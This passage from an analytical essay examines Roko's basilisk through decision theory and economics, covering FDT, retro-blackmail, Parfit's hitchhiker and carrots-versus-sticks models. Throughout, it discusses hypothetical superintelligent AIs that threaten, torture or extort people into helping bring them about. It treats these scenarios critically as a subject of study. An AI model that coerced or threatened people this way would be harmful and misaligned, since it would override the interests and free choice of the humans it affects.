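|---|---|---|
| **Bob punishes refusal** | $10,000, because she pays | $10,000 if she pays, −$1,000 if she refuses |
| **Bob only bluffs** | $0, because she refuses | $10,000 if she pays, $0 if she refuses |

In the right-hand column, bluffing is never worse for Bob and is $1,000 better if Alice refuses, so he should bluff. If Alice can work that out, she should keep her money. Being a real punisher is better for Bob only in the left-hand column.

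Yudkowsky compared this to the prisoner's dilemma, where each player would most like to defect secretly while the other cooperates. Two agents need strong knowledge of each other to rule out that possibility, even when both are trying to reach a deal. He wrote that "literally nobody on Earth, including me" knew enough to set themselves up for blackmail, even deliberately. He also asked why anyone would try, since the only result would be to give a blackmailer a reason to carry out its threats. Raemon guesses that simulating an AI well enough to strike a specific deal with it would take at least a planet-sized brain.

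One commenter on Raemon's post asked why the AI should need any of this. If torture made people even slightly more likely to cooperate, it might be worth the resources. The comment got no answer, but the model suggests one. Suppose that a policy of punishing raises the chance that Alice pays from zero to *p*. Bob gains from the policy if

*p* × 10,000 > (1 − *p*) × 1,000,

so *p* must be above 1 in 11. If punishing her costs him only $1, *p* need only be above 1 in 10,001. The commenter is right that a tiny effect could be enough for an AI with vast resources. But the effect has to come from the policy itself. If Alice would be equally frightened of a Bob who was bluffing, real punishment adds nothing to *p*, and even a $1 punishment is a waste.

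Alice also has to predict what Bob will do if she pays. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, a study of coercion between states, argues that a threat needs a credible assurance that the target will be safe if it complies. Greater power makes the threat more credible but the assurance less credible. The basilisk has one advantage over a powerful state, in that leaving people alone takes fewer resources than torturing them. But an AI that punished the least generous half of donors, as Roko imagined, would give them no assurance that paying would keep them safe.

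#### Whether a rough model is enough

The worried user had hoped to hear that no human could know enough, but was not convinced. The user argued that a beginner can't predict the next move of Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, but can predict that it will usually give up a pawn rather than a queen. Perhaps people can similarly predict that a superintelligence would want to exist and would use threats to bring that about. A commenter replied that people understand chess well and have watched many games, while nobody has a comparable understanding of acausal trade. The user answered that the rules of chess alone show that queens matter more than pawns.

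The user is probably right about chess, but the rules of chess also define winning. No comparable rules establish whether a superintelligence gains by torturing people who ignored it, which depends on how those people would respond and which decision theory the AI follows.

The user also recalled that Yudkowsky seemed to favour cooperating with a "paperclip maximiser", an AI that cares only about making paperclips, in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma across two universes. If humans can know enough about such an AI to trade with it, they can presumably know enough for it to blackmail them. But whoever writes a thought experiment can stipulate what the paperclip maximiser is like, which nobody can do for an AI that people have yet to build.

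*Roko's basilisk may work on humans* makes the argument more carefully. Most of a superintelligent mind is irrelevant to the decision to punish, so a human can ignore it. The only relevant part is the short argument for punishing, which a human can follow. The post then considers whether the AI could run through the argument in a sealed-off part of its mind, as a human would, and discard the conclusion. It concedes that if a logical decision theorist could do this, the human must have been wrong to think the argument sound.

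That concession undermines most of the case. A person can follow a short argument without knowing whether a much more capable mind would find a flaw in it. Two calculators give the same answer to 6288 + 1048 because nothing further could change it. But the argument for punishing depends on premises about costs, rival agents and human psychology, any of which could change the AI's answer.

Raemon's post makes the issue harder by quoting Andrew Critch, who thinks that agents would not need to simulate each other at all. They could write short proofs about each other instead, and Critch's example is a result called Payor's lemma. Let *x* mean "both programs cooperate", and let □*x* mean "there is a proof of *x*". Suppose that each program is built to cooperate if it can prove □*x* → *x*, which says that a proof of their cooperation would be enough to bring it about. Their cooperation then follows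 in six lines:

1. *x* → (□*x* → *x*), which is true whatever *x* is.
2. □*x* → □(□*x* → *x*), because a proof of *x* can be extended, using line 1, into a proof of □*x* → *x*.
3. □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*, because of how the programs are built.
4. □*x* → *x*, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□*x* → *x*), because lines 1 to 4 are a proof of line 4.
6. *x*, from lines 3 and 5.

Neither program has run the other, and neither needs a planet-sized brain. One anxious reader commented that this made the idea "a bit more scary", understandably, since it undercuts the reassurance Raemon had just given. But the argument depends on line 3, a fact about how both programs work. A person in 2010 or 2026 knows no such fact about a future superintelligence, and she isn't that kind of program herself. Short proofs greatly reduce the computing that two agents need, but each agent still has to know what the other is.

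A commenter on the 2026 post suggested writing pseudocode for an agent that reasons its way into believing that it faces acausal blackmail, and then checking each step. The checks would include whether it is rational for the agent to believe in the blackmailer in all its detail, and whether it is ever rational to punish a copy because the original imagined that it might have one. This would be a better test than comparing superintelligences to chess programs, because the reasoning would have to be written out in full.

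#### How small the probability can get

One of the people answering the worried user recalled an earlier discussion in which somebody had suggested that the AI might punish a person on even a small chance that doing so was worthwhile. The question was whether a superintelligence could really push that chance below something like 1 in 10²⁴. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author on functional decision theory, reportedly answered "Flatly: yes." The reason given was that a superintelligence would know that the person had no way of knowing what it would do.

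This claim is second-hand and comes with hardly any argument, but it isn't absurd. The AI would be judging whether a particular person's vague fears had tracked its actual reasoning. An engineer wouldn't give a child's drawing of a jet engine even a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a working blueprint. The person answering the worried user similarly argued that someone who has done nothing resembling mathematics is nowhere near having a good enough model, and that the AI can see this.

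But 1 in 10²⁴ is the AI's probability, and a frightened person has to use her own. She might be 99% sure that Soares is right about how superintelligences reason, but nobody can be sure to one part in 10²⁴. Even if the knowledge objection makes the basilisk very unlikely to work, she still has some probability to multiply by an enormous harm.

Looking for more certainty doesn't help. If understanding the AI in detail is what makes people targets, studying the problem increases their risk. Raemon thinks that explanations rarely satisfy people who keep looking for certainty, and recommends sleep, exercise, friends and possibly a therapist.

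### Pascal's wager and the AIs that would punish donors

The basilisk clearly resembles Pascal's wager, and *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* discusses its debt to older religious arguments. Philosophy Now's *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* lists the main objections to the wager, including that people can't force themselves to believe something and that an infinite reward is hard to make sense of. These two objections don't carry over to the basilisk, because it demands help rather than faith and its punishment can be finite. The many-gods objection, that there are many possible gods and some might punish belief in the wrong one, applies almost unchanged.

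LessWrong users have proposed many rivals to the basilisk. In one proposal, two possible AIs hate each other, and each tortures the people who helped the other. *Many gods refutation and instrumental goals (proper one)*, a LessWrong discussion, includes an AI that punishes people for obeying the original basilisk. Another commenter proposed an AI that regrets its own existence, and someone else suggested one that rewards people for wasting time on the subject by giving their simulated copies coupons for unlimited free ice cream.

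Rivals change the calculation. Let *p* still be the probability that an AI will exist and punish a person who doesn't give, and let *q* be the probability of an equally harsh AI that punishes her if she does. Giving now looks better only if

(*p* − *q*) × *H* > *C*.

If *p* is Roko's 1 in 500 and *q* is 1 in 600, the difference is 1 in 3,000. That is below the earlier threshold of 1 in 2,500, so she should keep her money even though the AI that wants it is the more likely of the two.

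This works less well when the harm is enormous. With a billion years of torture, the threshold falls to 1 in 2.5 billion, and the two probabilities would have to match almost exactly to cancel out. The rivals still weaken Roko's argument somewhat, because her choice then depends on which of two tiny probabilities is larger. If *q* exceeds *p* by the threshold amount, the calculation implies that she should refuse, whatever the sacrifice.

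#### Whether some demands are more predictable

Defenders of the basilisk reply that *p* is clearly larger. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* argues that an AI has an obvious reason to want to exist, whatever else it wants. A god who punishes believers is as easy to imagine as one who punishes unbelievers, but an AI that punishes people for helping to create it seems much odder. The basilisk would also come from Earth, perhaps within decades, unlike most beings a philosopher could invent.

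A participant in the many-gods discussion argued that future AIs will not be random draws from the space of possible minds, because people build AI to do useful things and most possible minds couldn't do anything useful. The AIs that might exist are therefore a tiny and unusual fraction of the possible ones, and nobody can assume that their demands cancel out. The participant added that the conclusion might still be right. This is a fair criticism of anyone who dismisses the basilisk by listing other imaginable AIs.

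The worried user added that the basilisk is famous. People who cannot communicate often settle on whichever option stands out, known as a Schelling point. If only one threat is well known, future AIs might expect people to respond to that one. A user called Interstice replied that fame among people who know almost nothing about superintelligence has very little influence on which AI gets built.

Interstice also asked which AI a donor would be helping to bring about. Making one AI more likely makes others less likely, and those others have reason to object. The worried user suggested that small changes to an AI might not matter, since a person who loses a single brain cell still thinks of herself as the same person. Interstice answered that an AI has little reason to threaten a donor who can change it only slightly. Finally, the user suggested that a superintelligence might care about even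 a tiny change in its chances of controlling the future. But then any other AI that stood to gain or lose control would care just as much.

According to the 2026 post, the rival AIs might solve this by cooperating, because logical decision theories are meant to solve coordination problems, and AIs that can compete acausally should also be able to agree on a common demand. But they could just as easily agree to leave people alone. Which agreement they would reach depends on whether norms against threats can form among many agents.

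People who took such threats seriously expected different demands, which is the strongest evidence that the demand isn't predictable. A person who wanted to obey "the basilisk" would first have to choose between them. Roko's AI wanted donors to spend their money on reducing existential risk. The 2026 post concludes that a rational person trapped by the argument would speed up AI progress, and suggests that alignment researchers in that position consider resigning. An AI like Roko's would probably regard that as sabotage. Ziz LaSota feared AIs that would torture her for trying to save the world.

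The defenders are right that the probabilities need not cancel. But they can predict only that many AIs would prefer to exist, and it takes several further steps to get from there to an AI that tortures people who didn't help. Giving in could also attract new threats. Interstice compared it to paying the Danegeld, the tribute that English kings paid to Viking raiders, who then came back for more. A commenter on the 2026 post wrote that an extreme harm has to be likely enough as well as bad enough. Pascal's mugging is the problem of how far a huge harm can make up for a tiny probability, and appealing to rival AIs doesn't solve it.

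### Promises have the same problems

Suppose the AI promises to reward its supporters instead of punishing everyone else. By the time it comes to power, they have already donated, and every reward takes resources from its own goals, so a CDT agent would reward nobody. The AI would do best if people believed the promise and it never had to keep it, so a donor would need to predict the AI as closely as the target of a threat would. Follow-through is, if anything, a bigger problem for promises than for threats, because keeping a promise uses resources even when the promise has worked.

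Some philosophers have nevertheless thought that rationality treats threats and promises differently. As MacIntosh (2022) describes it, David Gauthier's 1984 theory made it rational to carry out both threats and assurances, while his later theory, in *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994), allowed only assurances. The distinction has some appeal, because a borrower who repays a loan can still be better off than if she had never promised anything, whereas a threatener who has to carry out his threat is worse off than if he had never made it. His threat has failed, and carrying it out harms him too.

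But if the threatener had good reason to expect nine targets in ten to give in, he can reply that he took a good gamble and lost, which doesn't usually make the gamble irrational. To show that he was wrong to threaten anyone, one would have to show that fewer targets would give in than he expected, or that threats have some drawback that promises don't. The follow-through and knowledge objections show neither, so they can't by themselves explain why promises should do better than threats.

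The knowledge objection may also be temporary. One commenter on Raemon's post agreed that acausal extortion between humans and AIs probably doesn't work, but worried about what happens after somebody builds advanced AI. Two AIs that could inspect each other's code might know enough to make threats credible, and the same knowledge would make promises credible.

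## 2015 to 2018: why a policy of refusal can make blackmail pointless

Two AIs that could read each other's code would also know whether the other gives in to threats, and a threatener gains nothing by threatening a target that never will. In his first reply to Roko in 2010, Yudkowsky wrote that there was an "obvious equilibrium" in which people accept every beneficial acausal trade and ignore every attempt at acausal blackmail. He conceded that proving this would require working out his timeless decision theory in more detail.

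An equilibrium is a pair of policies that neither side would gain by changing alone. In the model of Roko's argument, Alice and Bob have an equilibrium of the kind Yudkowsky described. If Alice leaves Bob nothing, regardless of what she finds in his code, he does best as the program that never punishes. And if he never punishes, she does best by keeping her money.

But they have another equilibrium, in which Bob's policy is to punish refusal and Alice pays. She would lose more by refusing, and he collects her money without having to punish her. So Yudkowsky was right that the equilibrium he described exists, but this doesn't show that rational agents would end up in it. Researchers at his institute tried to show that a better decision theory would lead them to it.

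### When the blackmailer already has the code

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), an extended version of a paper for a 2015 conference, imagines a wealthy AI that trades on the stock market. A researcher gets the AI's source code and can use it to predict exactly what the AI would do. The researcher also has a virus that would crash the market and cost each of them at least $150 million. Once released, the virus lies dormant for a day, and the AI can stop it only by paying $100 million. The researcher is cautious and will release the virus only if the AI is sure to pay.

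Once the virus is released, an AI that follows CDT pays, because it can only choose between losing $100 million and losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. If the AI had been certain to refuse, the researcher would have had no reason to release the virus, and the AI would have lost nothing.

An AI that follows CDT can prepare for this problem. If it expects somebody to steal its code next week, it will rewrite itself today as an agent that refuses, because the thief will then read the new code. In the harder case, which Soares and Fallenstein call retro-blackmail, the researcher has already stolen the AI's original code when the AI gets a chance to rewrite itself. The researcher knows about this chance and uses a copy of the original code to predict whether the AI will take it.

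The AI's losses depend on what it does and on what the copy does:

| | The copy rewrites itself | The copy doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI rewrites itself** | No virus, loses nothing | Virus, refuses, loses $150 million |
| **The AI doesn't** | No virus, loses nothing | Virus, pays, loses $100 million |

Under CDT, the AI treats the copy's choice as fixed, since nothing the AI does now can affect it. Rewriting itself makes no difference in the left-hand column and costs another $50 million in the right-hand column, so the AI doesn't do it. The copy reasons the same way, so the researcher releases the virus and collects $100 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that the AI might even pay $49 million to stop somebody from fixing it.

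This is again the prisoner's dilemma with a copy, so only the top-left and bottom-right outcomes, where both players make the same choice, can happen. An agent that understood this would rewrite itself and lose nothing.

Soares and Fallenstein propose two changes to CDT. The first is to choose a policy, a rule for what to do after each possible observation, and then stick to it. An agent that chose the policy "if the virus appears, refuse" would be safe from the ordinary version of the blackmail, but it would still fall for retro-blackmail if it thought of the copy's choice as independent of its own. So the second change is for the agent to treat the copy's choice as settled along with its own, as logical decision theories do. They admit that nobody has a fully satisfactory formal account of what it means to suppose that an algorithm gives a different answer than it actually does.

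EDT already lets a choice count as evidence about a copy, but it has its own weakness. Suppose there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost the AI $150 million. An honest researcher who knows whether there is a scandal sends a letter asking for $100 million in exactly two cases: there is no scandal and the AI will pay, or there is a scandal and it won't. When the letter arrives, paying would be evidence that there is no scandal, so an AI that follows EDT pays. It loses $100.2 million on average, including losses from the scandal, while an AI that ignores the letter loses $0.6 million. This problem is called evidential blackmail, although the researcher doesn't threaten to do anything.

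### Mechanical blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares used a simpler example in 2017. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both him and his target. He has written a program that will publish it, costing each of them $1,000,000, unless the target sends him $1,000 within 24 hours. He can't stop the program once it is running. He predicts the target's choices perfectly, and he starts the program only if he predicts that she will pay.

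This is a threat by Schelling's test, because he would much rather not publish. But he no longer has to decide whether to follow through, because the program carries out the threat. The objection that Roko's AI would have no reason to punish anyone therefore doesn't apply to this blackmailer.

If the target follows CDT or EDT, she pays. She learns from the letter that the program is running, and she would rather lose $1,000 than $1,000,000. The blackmailer knows she will pay, so he sends the letter.

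Functional decision theory reaches a different answer in four steps:

1. Suppose that her decision procedure, on receiving the letter, outputs "pay". The blackmailer will have predicted this and started the program, so she loses $1,000.
2. Suppose that it outputs "refuse". He will have predicted this too and left the program alone, so she loses nothing.
3. Losing nothing is better, so she refuses.
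4. The blackmailer can follow the first three steps, so he never starts the program.

She would reason like this even with the letter in her hand. She takes the letter into account, since she is working out the best response to one, but her response also determines whether letters come. Refusing never makes her worse off against a perfect predictor, because the only outcome in which it would can't happen.

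Yudkowsky and Soares also appeal to precommitment. A target who follows CDT would pay for the chance to bind herself to refuse before the blackmailer makes his prediction. They argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one had. The target would then not need to foresee every blackmailer and make a separate commitment against each.

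All this depends on the blackmailer starting the program only if he expects payment. If he would start it regardless of what she would do, she should pay under functional decision theory. Threateners who commit to carrying out their threats regardless are a separate problem.

### How accurate the blackmailer has to be

No real blackmailer is a perfect predictor. Suppose that he is right with probability *p*, whether his target would pay or refuse. Someone who would pay gets a letter with probability *p*, so her average loss is 1,000*p*. Someone who would refuse gets one only when he makes a mistake, and her average loss is 1,000,000(1 − *p*). Refusing is better when

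1,000,000(1 − *p*) < 1,000*p*,

that is, when *p* is above about 0.999.

| Accuracy | Average cost of paying $1,000 | Average cost of refusing | Largest demand worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $900 | $100,000 | About $111,000 |
| 99% | $990 | $10,000 | About $10,100 |
| 99.9% | $999 | $1,000 | About $1,001 |
| 99.99% | $999.90 | $100 | About $100 |

Yudkowsky and Soares give a similar example, in which the blackmailer mistakes 0.09% of refusers for payers. Refusing then costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000, so their agent refuses, even after she gets a letter and knows that he misjudged her. They add that she would pay if the error rate were 0.011%. This is presumably a slip for 0.11%, since at 0.011% refusing would cost only $110 on average.

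A comment on *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's "On Functional Decision Theory"*, a LessWrong post defending functional decision theory (FDT), says a "trivial calculation" shows that winning agents don't give in to blackmail. The calculation is trivial, but it shows this only when the blackmailer is a very good predictor. If his predictions are right 90% of the time, FDT recommends paying him anything up to about $111,000. A commenter on *Iran and FDT*, which applies the theory to Iran's conflict with the United States, asked people to stop saying that FDT tells them never to give in to threats. FDT recommends refusing only when opponents can simulate them well enough and act on the simulation.

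The last column of the table implies that the better a blackmailer can predict a target who reasons this way, the less he can get out of her. A superintelligence would presumably be an excellent predictor, so refusal should work best against it. But if the punishment were severe, its predictions would have to be very accurate for refusal to be the better choice. In the earlier example, Roko's donor loses 40 units of wellbeing by giving and 100,000 if punished, so refusing is better only if the AI mistakes fewer than about one in 2,500 refusers for payers.

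The blackmailer's overall accuracy can also be misleading, because a refuser is hurt only when he mistakes her for a payer. That mistake costs him $1,000,000 too, so he has good reason to avoid it. Suppose he is so cautious that he misses half the people who would pay, but sends a letter to only one refuser in 10,000. On average, paying then costs $500 and refusing costs $100, so refusing is still better even though he predicts payers poorly.

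How the blackmailer makes his predictions also matters. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, points out that a predictor might do well without modelling anyone's reasoning. In Newcomb's problem, perhaps Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, and the predictor only checks where people come from. An agent following functional decision theory would treat this as a mere correlation and take both boxes. By the same logic, the agent would pay a blackmailer who chose his targets by nationality, because refusing wouldn't change anyone's nationality. MacAskill doubts that there is a sharp line between this kind of predictor and one that models the agent. If there isn't, it will sometimes be unclear whether the theory recommends refusing.

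### Parfit's hitchhiker

An agent that refused every request for money would be safe from blackmail but useless as a trading partner. Parfit's hitchhiker, a thought experiment named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, tests whether functional decision theory has this problem. A woman is dying in the desert when a driver offers to take her to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't make her pay once they arrive, but can tell with 99% accuracy whether she is lying. Dying would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000.

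Once in the city, a passenger who follows CDT has nothing to gain by paying. A passenger who follows EDT doesn't pay either, because she already knows that she is safe, and learning that she was about to lose $1,000 would be bad news. Neither can honestly promise to pay, so the driver almost always leaves them behind. A passenger who follows functional decision theory pays, because if her decision procedure's output in the city were "don't pay", the driver would probably have seen this in the desert and left her there.

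The sums of money are the same as in mechanical blackmail, and so is the final choice between handing over $1,000 and keeping it. With perfect predictors, the results are:

| | The driver | The blackmailer |
|---|---|---|
| **Would hand over $1,000** | Saves her, and she loses $1,000 | Sends a letter, and she loses $1,000 |
| **Would not** | Leaves her, and she loses $1,000,000 | Leaves her alone, and she loses nothing |

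Under the theory, an agent treats threats and promises the same way, by considering what would happen if its decision procedure gave each answer. If the driver predicts payment, the hitchhiker ends up far better off than her baseline, which was death, but if the blackmailer predicts payment, the target ends up worse off than if he had been left alone. So it is worth being someone who predictably pays the driver and refuses to pay the blackmailer.

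Refusing the blackmailer is worthwhile only if he predicts correctly more than 99.9% of the time, but paying the driver is worthwhile even if the driver predicts only slightly better than chance. If the driver is right with probability *p*, a hitchhiker who would pay loses 1,000*p* + 1,000,000(1 − *p*) on average, and one who wouldn't loses 1,000,000*p*. Paying is therefore better whenever *p* is above about 0.5003.

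This is because a correct prediction by the driver is worth nearly $1,000,000 to an honest hitchhiker, whereas a correct prediction by the blackmailer saves a refuser only $1,000 and a mistake costs her $1,000,000. The gap depends on the stakes. If the lift were worth only $1,500 to the hitchhiker, the driver would have to be right at least 75% of the time for keeping the promise to be worthwhile. With the original figures, an agent who follows the same theory both keeps promises and gives in to threats when the predictor's accuracy is between just over 50% and 99.9%, and she refuses threats only when it is higher.

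### Refusing with the letter in hand

The theory's critics mostly accept that being the kind of person who refuses is useful, but they deny that refusing is rational for somebody who already has the letter. Schwarz, who had reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, imagines a person whose secret will ruin her unless she pays a blackmailer $1. He calls the advice to refuse "insane", because she can no longer avoid being blackmailed. He also assumes that she will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing can't discourage future blackmailers.

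Some LessWrong users replied that this could never happen to someone who refuses, because the blackmailer would have foreseen the refusal. That is true only if he predicts perfectly, and Schwarz's blackmailer is merely extremely reliable. But the example requires more accuracy than it seems to. If ruin would cost the victim $1,000,000, functional decision theory recommends refusing a $1 demand only when the blackmailer is wrong less than about once in a million times. Otherwise, it recommends paying, as Schwarz does.

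MacAskill makes a similar objection based on a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. By this principle, an agent who knows exactly what each option will bring should choose the best one. The target of mechanical blackmail knows that paying will cost her $1,000 and refusing will cost her $1,000,000, so she should pay.

In his own example, Bomb, the last person in the universe must take one of two open boxes. Taking the right-hand box costs $100. Taking the left-hand box is free, but it contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death. A long-dead predictor put the bomb there because it predicted that she would go right. It would have kept the box empty if it had predicted that she would go left. The predictor makes a mistake once in a trillion trillion times. Under functional decision theory, she should take the box with the bomb, because a policy of going left saves $100 almost every time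 and the risk of death is small enough to accept unless she values her life at more than $10²⁶.

In the comments, Abram Demski, who also works on decision theory, defended this verdict. He thinks a decision should be judged by the odds that applied before the agent learned which situation she was in. He compared complaining about the bomb to taking an excellent bet, losing, and then calling the bet irrational. MacAskill had objected that judging by earlier beliefs would make someone order an avocado sandwich even after learning she preferred hummus. Demski replied that the best policy by her earlier beliefs is to order whichever she turns out to prefer, so she can still use what she has learned.

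The reply about sandwiches works, but the gambling analogy is less convincing, because a gambler who has lost can't take back her bet, while the woman with the bomb in front of her can still take the other box. She is more like a gambler who could walk away without paying. Demski could answer that a good predictor would rarely have offered such favourable odds to someone who would walk away. That explains why it is good to be a person who pays her debts, but the critics already accept this.

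*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a 2026 defence of a modified version of the theory, compares Bomb to ransomware. Criminals encrypt a company's data only if they predict that it will pay. A company that would refuse is almost always safe, though very rarely the criminals misjudge it and it loses its data. Game theorists are used to policies that lose in one branch to gain in the others. According to the post, critics are judging the choice within the losing branch while defenders are judging the whole policy, and they can't settle which of them is right by appealing to the word "rational".

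In *On Functional Decision Theory (Wolfgang Schwarz)*, a discussion of the critique, a LessWrong user called dxu argued that the person with the letter should refuse even from her own point of view. She can't be sure she is real, since she might be the hypothetical version of herself whose response the blackmailer is trying to predict. If she refuses, she is very probably hypothetical, and her refusal protects the real person from getting a letter.

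Another user replied that a blackmailer could predict her choice from body language, without creating anyone who might wonder whether she was real. If he did run a conscious simulation, and it cared about the original, CDT might also recommend refusing, because the simulation's choice would causally affect what happened to the original. But with the figures from mechanical blackmail, she would have to be more than 99.9% sure that she was the simulation for CDT to recommend refusing. A commenter on MacAskill's essay pointed out that even then, this argument wouldn't persuade a purely selfish person. If she is a simulation that will end as soon as she chooses, her choice makes no difference to her, so she may as well act as though she were real.

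### Becoming someone who refuses

Schwarz, one of the critics, would get the benefits of refusal by keeping CDT and changing what the agent wants. Someone proud enough to prefer ruining the blackmailer to paying him will refuse, and a good predictor will leave her alone. In mechanical blackmail, spiting him would have to be worth more than $999,000 to her. This would work, but her pride would also make her refuse a blackmailer who couldn't predict her at all. She would then lose $1,000,000, whereas an agent following functional decision theory would pay $1,000.

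MacAskill would use CDT to judge acts and dispositions separately. The best disposition is to refuse, because having it causes predictors to leave her alone, but once she has the letter, the best act is to pay. On this view, refusing is an irrational act that comes from a rational disposition. He says much the same about Parfit's hitchhiker.

Retro-blackmail is a problem for this solution. If the researcher already has the AI's original code, acquiring a disposition to refuse can't change what the researcher does, so an AI that follows CDT has no reason to acquire one. An AI whose code was public from the beginning could always be in this position.

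*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) argues that people are in a better position. It proposes that everyone commit now to doing whatever it would have been good to have committed to beforehand. This single commitment covers both refusing the blackmailer and paying the driver, and nobody has to say that either act is rational in itself. The post argues that humans hardly need to worry about retro-blackmail, because nobody has been modelling them in enough detail.

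This seems true of Roko's donors, because the AI doesn't exist yet. A donor who resolves today to ignore its threats does so before it has predicted anything, so even a causal decision theorist could approve. But she also has to be able to keep her resolution, since a good predictor would foresee if she would abandon it under pressure. The post treats it as an empirical question whether people could keep such a commitment when their lives were at stake.

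## What threats and promises cost, and how bad a threat can be

Some people who resolved to refuse would give in, so an AI that wanted their help would have to estimate how many. It would also have to compare threatening people with paying them. Yudkowsky's objection that punishing people would waste the AI's resources applies only to the threats. Economists who study law enforcement have compared punishments with rewards, usually under the heading of carrots and sticks.

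Ben-Shahar and Bradford (2011) point out in *Reversible Rewards* that a threat costs its maker when it fails, whereas a promise does so when it succeeds.

### Counting the refusers

Suppose that one person's compliance is worth 10 to the AI, that punishing someone costs it 1, and that rewarding someone costs it 4. (The figures are made up.) A share *f* of the targets refuse threats, and everyone accepts the reward. The AI always does what it said it would, and the targets know this. Then the AI earns, per target,

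10(1 − *f*) − *f* = 10 − 11*f* from threats, and

10 − 4 = 6 from rewards.

| Share who refuse threats | Threats earn | Rewards earn |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 6 |
| 20% | 7.8 | 6 |
| 36% | About 6 | 6 |
| 50% | 4.5 | 6 |
| 91% | About 0 | 6 |

Threats pay better until *f* passes 4/11, or about 36%. More generally, if compliance is worth *V*, punishing costs *k* and rewarding costs *r*, threats pay better while

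*f* < *r* / (*V* + *k*).

The resources used for punishing matter little here. If punishing used none, the threshold would rise only from 36% to 40%. The AI loses mainly because refusers don't give it the 10, so the argument from wasted resources is really an argument about refusal. An AI that couldn't make promises would still gain by threatening people as long as fewer than about 91% of them refused.

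*Carrots vs. Sticks* (Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest, 2017) instead assumes that the same number of people comply under either method, so only the cost of enforcement matters. If a reward and a punishment cost the same, rewards are cheaper when more than half of the targets refuse. If a reward costs four times as much, as in the example, rewards are cheaper only when more than 80% refuse. This threshold is far above 36% because switching to rewards no longer persuades anyone to comply. The 36% threshold applies if refusers will accept a fair deal, as agents following functional decision theory would.

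The example also assumes that people believe promises and threats equally, which is reasonable because people can doubt that either will be carried out. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* that an AI could make both credible by visibly changing its goals so that it hated breaking its word.

An AI that could predict each person's response would do better by using both threats and rewards. It could threaten the people who would give in and offer the reward to those who wouldn't, gaining 10 − 4*f* per target without ever punishing anybody. But then people who refuse threats would get a reward, while people who give in would get nothing. Anyone who understood this would want to be someone who refuses, and if everyone became one, the AI would have to reward them all.

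Ben-Shahar and Bradford combine the two methods differently. In their example, a violator gains $80 from something that costs the enforcer $100, and each dollar of punishment costs the enforcer $1.50. Deterring him by punishment alone would cost $120 if she had to carry it out, and buying him off would cost $80. Instead, she puts $48 into a fund that she can't take back. If he stops, he gets the $48. If he doesn't, the fund pays for a $32 punishment, which leaves him with $48 of his $80. He is indifferent between the two, so a dollar or two more in the fund makes him stop.

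This costs slightly more than half as much as the plain reward, and the money in the fund makes the punishment credible. But the violator ends up $32 below his baseline whichever option he takes, so someone with a refusal policy would have good reason to treat the whole offer as a threat.

### What "inefficient" means

Now suppose that complying makes the target worse off by 20 and still benefits the AI by only 10, and that the target gains exactly as much as the AI gives up. The AI would give up at most 10 in return for compliance, and the target would want at least 20, so no promise can work, but a threat to make the target worse off by more than 20 can.

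| | AI | Target | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threat or promise | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Target complies under threat | +10 | −20 | −10 |
| Target refuses and suffers a punishment of 25 | −1 | −25 | −26 |

The successful threat is inefficient because the two of them together lose 10, even though the AI gains 10. De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci (2009) make the general point in *Carrots versus sticks*. Enforcement by reward is always Pareto efficient, which here means that nobody ends up worse off. Enforcement by punishment may not even be Kaldor-Hicks efficient, a weaker standard that requires only that the winners gain enough that they could compensate the losers.

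Rewards have this advantage because the target can turn them down. Eaton and Engers (1994), in *Threats and Promises*, apply the same reasoning to a country whose pollution harms its neighbour. If the country would lose more by stopping than the neighbour suffers, the neighbour offers nothing and the pollution continues, which is efficient.

None of this gives a threatener a reason to stop unless it cares about the combined outcome for both parties or expects to suffer a loss itself. Tobias Baumann, who works on preventing suffering on an astronomical scale, suggests in *Factors of extortion scenarios* how a threatener might come to expect such a loss. An agent that follows an acausal decision theory may believe that if it decides to extort others, similar agents will probably decide to extort it. In the example above, an agent that was equally likely to be the threatener or the target would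 lose 5 on average in a world where everyone made such threats, so it would prefer a world where nobody did.

An AI that already rules the world knows it is not equally likely to be the threatener or the target. Baumann replies that an updateless agent might still choose as it would have before it knew which side it was on. That would protect people from an updateless AI's threats only if the threats were inefficient. If the target lost 5 by complying instead of 20, the average gain across the two sides would be 2.5. The argument would then give the AI no reason to avoid threats that always worked, even though a promise could produce the same gain.

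Roko's original threat wouldn't be inefficient if his premises were true, because he imagined donors giving up their disposable income to save an enormous number of lives, which is worth far more than it costs them. It is less clear why an AI with so much to gain wouldn't offer the donors a share of the gain instead of threatening them.

### One bullet for six billion people

The strongest result on the other side is the "multiplication effect". *Carrots, Sticks and the Multiplication Effect* (Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest, 2005) illustrates it with a dictator who has a single bullet. Everyone values their life at 1,000, and the dictator demands work that each person counts as a loss of 999. The first person obeys to avoid being shot, which leaves the dictator with the bullet to threaten the second person, and then the third. The dictator can therefore extract 999 from each of six billion people,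 even though the bullet could only ever inflict a single loss of 1,000.

In their model, the targets stand in a known order and the dictator punishes the first who disobeys. A single punishment that outweighs what one person loses by obeying is then enough for any number of people. Rewards, however, must go to each person who complies. If each person loses *C* by obeying, the dictator would need rewards worth at least *n* × *C* to get *n* people to obey.

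In their 2017 chapter, Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest allow for people who will disobey despite the threat. The threatener then needs one punishment for each of them and one more to frighten everyone else. If 360 out of 1,000 people refuse, the threatener needs 361 punishments.

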